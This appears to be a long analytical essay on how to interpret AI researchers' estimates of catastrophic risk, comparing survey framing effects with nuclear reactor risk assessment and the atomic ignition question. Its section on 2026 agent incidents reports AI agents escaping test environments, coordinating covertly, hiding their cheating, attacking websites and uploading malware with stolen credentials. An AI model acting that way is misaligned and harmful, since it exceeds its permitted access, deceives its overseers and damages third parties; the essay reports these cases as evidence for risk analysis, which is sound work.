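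The response rate matters less than the argument over it suggests. The formula for the true share of worried researchers doesn't include it, and depends only on how much more willing worried researchers are to answer. A higher response rate raises the lowest possible true share, but not to a very reassuring level. If 40% of respondents are worried, that minimum is 6% at a response rate of 15% and 1.6% at a rate of 4%. A more important difference is that AI Impacts paid its respondents and compared them with people who had not responded. The UCL team offered no payment, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

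O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object mainly to the questions AI Impacts asked. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

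AI Impacts agrees that its respondents are not reliable forecasters, but gives two reasons for asking them anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to show that this is false. Second, governments have to guess what a technology will do when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it.

The first reply seems right, though limited. A survey can show that many researchers take a danger seriously even if none of them can forecast it. The complaint about diversity is also weaker than it looks. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the published results show how widely the answers varied, though the habit of quoting only the median hides this.

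But AI Impacts' best defence against the charge of bias strengthens the UCL team's point about privileged knowledge. If researchers who have hardly thought about the subject give the same 5% as the whole sample, many of them cannot be drawing on much expertise. They may have made up the number on the spot, in which case it could depend heavily on how AI Impacts phrased the question and what form of answer it asked for.

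### What the wording can do

The questions about extinction also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who answers 5% might mean 1% for extinction and 4% for a future in which people survive but machines hold all the power, so "5% risk of extinction" is a misleading summary. AI Impacts accepts that its data cannot separate the two, and notes that researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked only about extinction by 2100, and Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts in that study gave a median of 3%.

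Of the three versions of the question, the one about loss of control drew higher estimates (median 10%, mean 19.4%) than the one about catastrophe from AI in general (median 5%, mean 16.2%). This is odd, because a catastrophe that results from people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine, so it seemed more likely.

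Respondents also gave lower numbers when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Almost anyone would count extinction or permanent disempowerment as "extremely bad", so the probability of an extremely bad outcome should be at least as high as the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Respondents to the five-outcome question also had to assume that very powerful AI will exist, which should raise the probability. Yet the mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question. People who have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may think harder about how likely those are.

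Both questions had a median of 5%, and AI Impacts considers the result robust because the medians were similar across its questions. Other surveys make it look less robust. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. They also mention the *NLP Community Metasurvey* (2022), in which only 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance should presumably find such a catastrophe plausible, though some may expect it only after 2100. The computational linguists may be less worried than other AI researchers, and only 327 of about 6,300 took part. But people may also be more willing to write "5%"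 than to call the same event plausible.

Wording had an even larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of progress. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Answers also depended on the format of the question. Respondents asked when a machine that could do every task would have a 50% chance of existing said 17 years on average, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34. Both gaps are framing effects, meaning they come from a question's wording or format rather than its content. Researchers this sensitive to framing when they forecast their own field are probably also sensitive to it when they forecast human extinction.

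### Round numbers and "1-in-X"

People asked for a percentage usually think of a whole number between 0 and 100. A researcher who believes the true chance is one in a million has no natural way to say so, and might write 1% to mean "very unlikely, but not impossible". The spread of the answers suggests that respondents did favour round numbers. The middle half spans 19 points, as it would if a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. Heavy rounding could also explain why the median has stayed at exactly 5% since 2016 while the mean has moved, because a large cluster of answers at 5% would keep the median there.

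Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depended heavily on how the question was asked. Some gave an ordinary probability. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If a researcher's estimate of 5% fell by the same factor, it would be roughly 1 in 20 million, and the contrast with the older technologies would disappear.

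Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that this effect undermines the survey's results. A person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had meant something minuscule. As far as Grace knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Grace also argues that people who think more about AI risk will come across other examples of rare events. If such examples lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers than everyone else, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

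The point about whole numbers is persuasive, but it only shows that researchers are not rounding up from one in a million. More troublingly, Karger's result suggests that people may have no definite probability in mind until the question supplies a scale. A 5% chance feels small on a scale from 0 to 100 but huge next to the chance of death by lightning. Even for influenza, which is far more familiar than extinction, two ways of asking about the same death rate gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 60 in an experiment that Slovic and colleagues described. The argument that relies on people who have thought more about AI risk is also weaker than it seems, because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about the risk because they are already worried.

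The "1-in-X" format can also bias answers. An example like lightning suggests that X should be in the hundreds of thousands, and someone with no firm opinion may answer accordingly. College graduates may also be more suggestible on this subject than AI researchers, who know the technology and work with numbers. A survey could test the effect on AI researchers by randomly assigning each of them one of the two formats. If their answers differed by a factor of two or three, the 5% would still be usable as a rough estimate. A difference of thousands of times would mean that the 5% shows little more than a belief that catastrophe is possible.

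For now, format is the only measurement problem that could account for all of the insiders' alarm. Correcting for nonresponse might lower a median of 5% to about 2%, and removing disempowerment from the question might lower it further, but even 1% or 2% would be an extraordinary probability of human extinction for people to assign to a technology they build.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

Other surveys seem to show far greater alarm than the AI Impacts survey, largely because they count much less severe outcomes as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In this kind of study, panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The panel met online three times between September and November 2025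 and considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put all 24 risks above 5% if governments and companies take practical and cost-effective precautions.

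Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it seems likelier that they were thinking of money and institutions than of a million deaths.

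The next table sets the study beside the LEAP forecasts and the AI Impacts survey.

| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid progress), medians |
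| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

The first two rows have the same deadline, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20 even if progress is rapid. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The AI Impacts figure is higher than LEAP's even though it covers a worse event, but its respondents had no deadline, so they could count every danger AI might ever pose.

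The definition is only part of the explanation. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers and governance researchers, rather than AI researchers in general. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities.

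Recruitment could have added to this. The team invited 826 experts directly, and 163 completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, so it is impossible to calculate a floor like the 6% in the AI Impacts survey.

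## The missing operating record

AI insiders may give high estimates of catastrophe risk because they lack the data that reassured other engineers. People who called nuclear and chemical plants safe could point to years of operation and measured failure rates for pumps, valves and switches. No AI more capable than people has ever run, so there is no operating record to rule out a high failure rate. A reasonable estimate therefore has to cover a wide range of rates, and the average over that range stays high. If this explanation is right, nuclear engineers should also have given high estimates before they had reactors to observe.

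### What an accident-free record can show

Suppose a machine has the same chance *p* of failing every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it runs for *n* years without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred years without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the machine fails less than 3% of the time per year. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year takes about 30,000 failure-free years.

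Reactors can build up that much experience because many run at once. Four hundred reactors accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years. An existential catastrophe would happen to all of humanity together, so each year without one adds only one year of experience. After a century of living safely with AI more capable than people, the bound would still be 3% a year.

An upper bound is not a best guess. To get a best guess, a statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. A common choice for accident rates is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. It works roughly as if the person had already seen *a* accidents in *b* years. After *k* real accidents in *T* years, the new mean is

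(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

If *T* and *k* are both zero, this is *a*/*b*, so the person still believes what they believed at the start. The table shows two imaginary experts whose priors both have *a* = 0.5. The worried one has *b* = 10 and the relaxed one has *b* = 10,000.

| Accident-free years | Worried expert's yearly estimate | Relaxed expert's yearly estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
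| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.0045% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0025% | 2 |

A long operating record brings the two experts' estimates close together even though they started a thousandfold apart, but without one they have no data to settle their disagreement. The unchanged median in the AI Impacts surveys is consistent with this, though rounding could also explain it.

The average of a wide range of estimates tends to be high because the highest values dominate it. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. Four of these six values are 1 in 1,000 or lower, yet the average is 1.9%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the 1 in 10. A thousand years without an accident would practically eliminate the two highest values and cut the average to about 1 in 7,000. A person asked for the probability of a single event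 should give the average, so someone who thinks the danger is probably tiny can still answer a few percent because they are uncertain.

### Estimating an accident from its parts

Reactor engineers first claimed that meltdowns were very rare before they had 30,000 years of operating experience. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance of a major accident. His team produced the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC, describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. This method estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the rates of the part failures and other events that lead to it.

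A hypothetical plant shows how the method works. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if both pumps also depend on one power cable that fails 1 time in 1,000, the cable becomes the main danger, and the core melts about once in 900,000 years. Analysts can measure how often pumps and cables fail without waiting for a meltdown, but if they overlook the cable, they underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven.

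WASH-1400 surprised the AEC, which had commissioned it. As the NRC's historian recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC let Rasmussen go ahead in May 1973 because a rough early estimate seemed to confirm the common belief that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the probability at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times higher. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. Engineers had paid more attention to dramatic failures, such as a burst reactor vessel.

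According to the NRC, limited data made the study's results uncertain, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid this. An outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected the study. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, objects that the team analysed only two reactor designs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019) criticises later assessments on similar grounds. It cites a backup system that was less reliable in practice than on paper, and sister plants whose results differed by a factor of 13.

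The later accident record suggests that the estimate was too low, but not absurdly so. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Excluding partial melts in small early reactors, five cores had melted, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This comparison is harsh on Rasmussen, because Chernobyl had a Soviet design that his team never studied and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. US reactors have had one core melt in more than 4,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of 1 in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would have been a little under a quarter, so the US record is compatible with the estimate.

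The gamma formula shows how much the accidents should have changed an analyst's estimate. Someone who began with *a* = 1 and *b* = 17,000, or 1 in 17,000, would have moved to 6/31,500 after five meltdowns, or about 1 in 5,000. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives 4/31,500, or about 1 in 8,000. The operating record therefore raised the estimate by a factor of two or three. Nobody can yet make this kind of correction for AI more capable than people, and nobody has a list of such a system's parts with measured failure rates.

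### The limits of testing software

Careful testing is not a good substitute for years of operation because it cannot establish very low failure rates for complex software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would need to check a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met the target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

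Programmers usually repair faults as they find them, so a program becomes more reliable during testing. But the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from six programs. For one of them, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

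Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by updating a gamma prior. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion and has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. A tester who has seen only 1,000 hours but claims even odds of a million must have begun the test already believing the program would last that long.

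A developer's good track record is not much help either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next attempt a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a laboratory whose first ten models were harmless would have to give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, or about 8%. That is close to what many insiders say, but most of it comes from assuming that the observer starts with no opinion. The same formula gives a laboratory's first model a 50% chance of disaster, which hardly anybody believed about the first chatbots.

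These limits vary across software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after 20 years and denied having set any fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that people then had to worry more about whether the test itself was right. They thought their basic message still held.

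That worry is greater with AI. A test predicts later behaviour only if it resembles real use, and nobody can run a realistic test of a situation in which an AI system could actually overpower humanity. Each new model also differs from the last. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so it is unclear how much the good behaviour of today's models should count in favour of a much more capable successor.

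### Experts who had no record and were calm

Missing data justifies a wide estimate, but early nuclear experts had hardly any data and many of them gave very low figures. In 1957, before any US commercial power reactor was running, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), a report on the worst accident that a large reactor could have. Its analysts estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, combined with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Its official summary calls such an accident "extremely unlikely". Wellock writes that the AEC polled experts and concluded that the probability was around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact size.

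A risk of one in a million per reactor-year adds up to 0.5% for 100 reactors running for 50 years. The reactor experts had no operating record, yet they gave a disaster with a few thousand deaths a tenth of the probability that the median AI researcher gives to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their estimate was probably too low. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts of radioactivity in the first 14,500 reactor-years. If the true rate had been one in a million, the chance of two or more such accidents would have been about 1 in 10,000.

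Other nuclear experts were much less calm. In 1950 the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee was alarmed by newly recognised ways that the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might run out of control and explode. The committee said its concerns would go away if someone could show that the probability of a disaster was only one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, was not alarmed. It was confident that it had not understated the consequences of an accident, but it had too little operating experience and computing power to calculate the probability, and the committee lacked the same data.

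The first calculations of reactor accident risk differed by many orders of magnitude. When the AEC updated WASH-740 in the mid-1960s, one contractor used the sparse operating data to estimate that the chance of a major accident was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Another estimate, based partly on judgment, put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered the results useless. A few years later, General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a 1 in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down after a common kind of disturbance. Independent experts in three countries put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figures "fake probabilities".

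A missing record therefore explains why experts disagree by enormous factors, but not why AI insiders tend to give high estimates. The average of a wide estimate is high only if the range includes high values. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over six values from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion is just as uncertain, in orders of magnitude, as the person who averaged 1.9%, but their average is about 1 in 5 million. Without data to correct either of them, a sceptic about AI risk can keep a low prior just as a worried researcher can keep a high one.

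The difference must come from what people believe about how the technology works. Physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no record of explosions, but they trusted their theory. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that reactor engineers had counted on the concrete and steel containment building to hold in all the radioactivity, so that "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". They lost that assurance only in 1966, when experts realised that a molten core might breach the containment of a large reactor.

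Many AI insiders do not think they have a barrier like that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Developers can still argue for safety without an operating record. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Such an argument depends partly on what the models it covers can do, so developers cannot assume it holds for AI more capable than people.

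### The agent incidents of 2026

Recent incidents may provide some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that use computers on their own to carry out tasks, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they coordinated the attack on a secret message board. They were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their misbehaviour, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

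Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

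These events did far less harm than an existential catastrophe would. Nuclear regulators have a method for learning from such events. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, uses a risk model of a US plant to calculate how likely core damage was, given a fault that actually occurred there. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In a hypothetical example from the Union of Concerned Scientists, inspectors find one of a plant's two emergency coolant pumps broken. A year with one pump broken raises the chance of a core melt from about 1 in 900,000 to about 1 in 90,000. Analysts can add up such probabilities over many plants and years to estimate how often cores will melt, even if none has melted yet.

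Near misses can give good warning of accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

Analysts would need to know how many AI incidents there have been to use them in this way. US law does not require OpenAI to disclose them, though the EU's AI Act may, according to Fortune. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that separates incidents from hazards, but its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment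 and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep the information investigators would need, and notes that aviation and other industries already collect data on near misses. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

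METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the closest thing to a shared incident list, contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in its logs. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

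Analysts would also need to know how many opportunities for failure there were. Anthropic is unusual in publishing such a number. It first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, or 1 in 47,000. That search missed a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four and nothing else as severe, or about 1 in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the later search included a huge number of tasks in which Claude had no chance to attack anybody, while the first covered a dangerous situation that ordinary users seldom create.

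The biggest obstacle is estimating how likely an incident was to lead to a catastrophe. The NRC can calculate how likely a broken pump was to lead to a meltdown because it models everything else that would have had to fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI could take control from humanity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, offered an informal substitute in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that compared with the cheating people had seen six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This describes how far the attack got, but a process can be halfway to disaster and still have almost no chance of finishing if the remaining steps are much harder or people stop it. METR judged that some incidents on its list came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue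 deployment, meaning AI running outside its developer's control. It also judged that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers can replay an accident. Anthropic restarted its models from points within the incidents and counted how often they went on to do harm. One internal model had stopped its attack after identifying its targets as real, but it carried on in most of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are conditional probabilities, like those the NRC calculates for a broken pump. They are less trustworthy, though, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their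 surroundings were simulated. Those models might behave better or worse when the danger is real.

Near misses can thus refute the claim that agents will never escape a test environment, work together against instructions or hide what they did. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes its own case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points" for threats that would otherwise be abstract. But incidents cannot show how likely the later steps towards a catastrophe are if those steps need abilities no current system has. Even with a complete list of this year's incidents, experts would have to rely on their priors for that part of the estimate.

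The incidents also came too late to explain the AI Impacts median of 5%, which dates from 2023. Insiders who have become more worried since July 2026 can cite at least some accidents.

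## Scientists who were alarmed by their own fields

Before AI researchers, other scientists feared that their own work could cause a catastrophe. Physicists designing the atomic bomb considered whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and in 2024 people who might have built mirror-image bacteria asked that nobody do so. If such alarm is common in new fields, AI insiders are less unusual than they seem when compared with the calm reactor engineers.

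### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, did the calculations. In an interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was quickly convinced. Compton remembered less certainty, writing that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that more experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan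 Project astrophysics*). Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a classified report on it, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion in each newly heated region produces energy faster than the region loses it.

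They estimated the energy gain using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They treated every sufficiently energetic collision between two nitrogen nuclei as a fusion and assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most favourable reaction. Energy is lost mainly through electrons. Fast particles from the fusion transfer energy to other nuclei and, more slowly, to the surrounding electrons. Hot electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is largely transparent to these X-rays.

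The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". A fire could sustain itself only if this ratio fell below 1. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their remark that it drops to "only about 1.6" just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. That temperature corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air around a bomb of the time reached about a million degrees.

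The hot region would also have to be large. The most energetic fusion products travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller fireball would lose the energy it needed to keep burning. Heating only the nuclei in a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take roughly a million times the energy of the first atomic bomb. A much larger fireball would not help, because X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

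Bethe had a second argument that did not depend on the details of the explosion. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, whose centres are about 20 million degrees. Even there, nuclear reactions take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel. He regarded this only as supporting evidence, since astronomers' estimates of temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical.

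The alarm ended in stages. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 still called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and much larger bombs were expected. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than it had calculated.

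Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, but three decades later he called it "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Before Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, disliked this at first but later decided it had calmed people's nerves, as *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts. Some unease probably remained, since James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Teller wrote that October that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts.

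### Three in a million, and the chance of a hidden mistake

The best-known probability from this episode is probably worthless. It comes from an interview with Compton about the fear of ignition, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed it was slightly less.

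Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no risk estimate or any basis for deriving one. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary about Compton's figure of three in a million, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. But Compton never corrected her, and Kent infers that Compton really did regard three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit would have meant an expected 7,000 deaths. The AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5% is more than 16,000 times that limit.

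If calculation showed that ignition was impossible, it may seem that the right probability was zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it was not. A safety argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

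Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million, so the reader should put the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report does, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals.

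Applying the same two guesses to the wartime work on ignition also gives a risk of about one in a million, even if the calculation itself put the risk at zero. Both guesses are arbitrary, so this doesn't confirm Compton's number, but a physicist in 1945 could have found no fault in Bethe's reasoning and still had reason to worry a little. Los Alamos made a serious modelling error in 1954. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

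In particle physics, the insiders were calm. Around 1999, members of the public worried that a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but reached that figure in about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

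The safety case had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected analysis still supported the physicists' conclusion, putting the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

Hidden mistakes in a risk estimate matter much less when the estimate is already high. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for them might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI as "very far from tiny". A flaw in the reasoning behind a 5% estimate could easily mean the true figure is lower.

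### The protests of 1945

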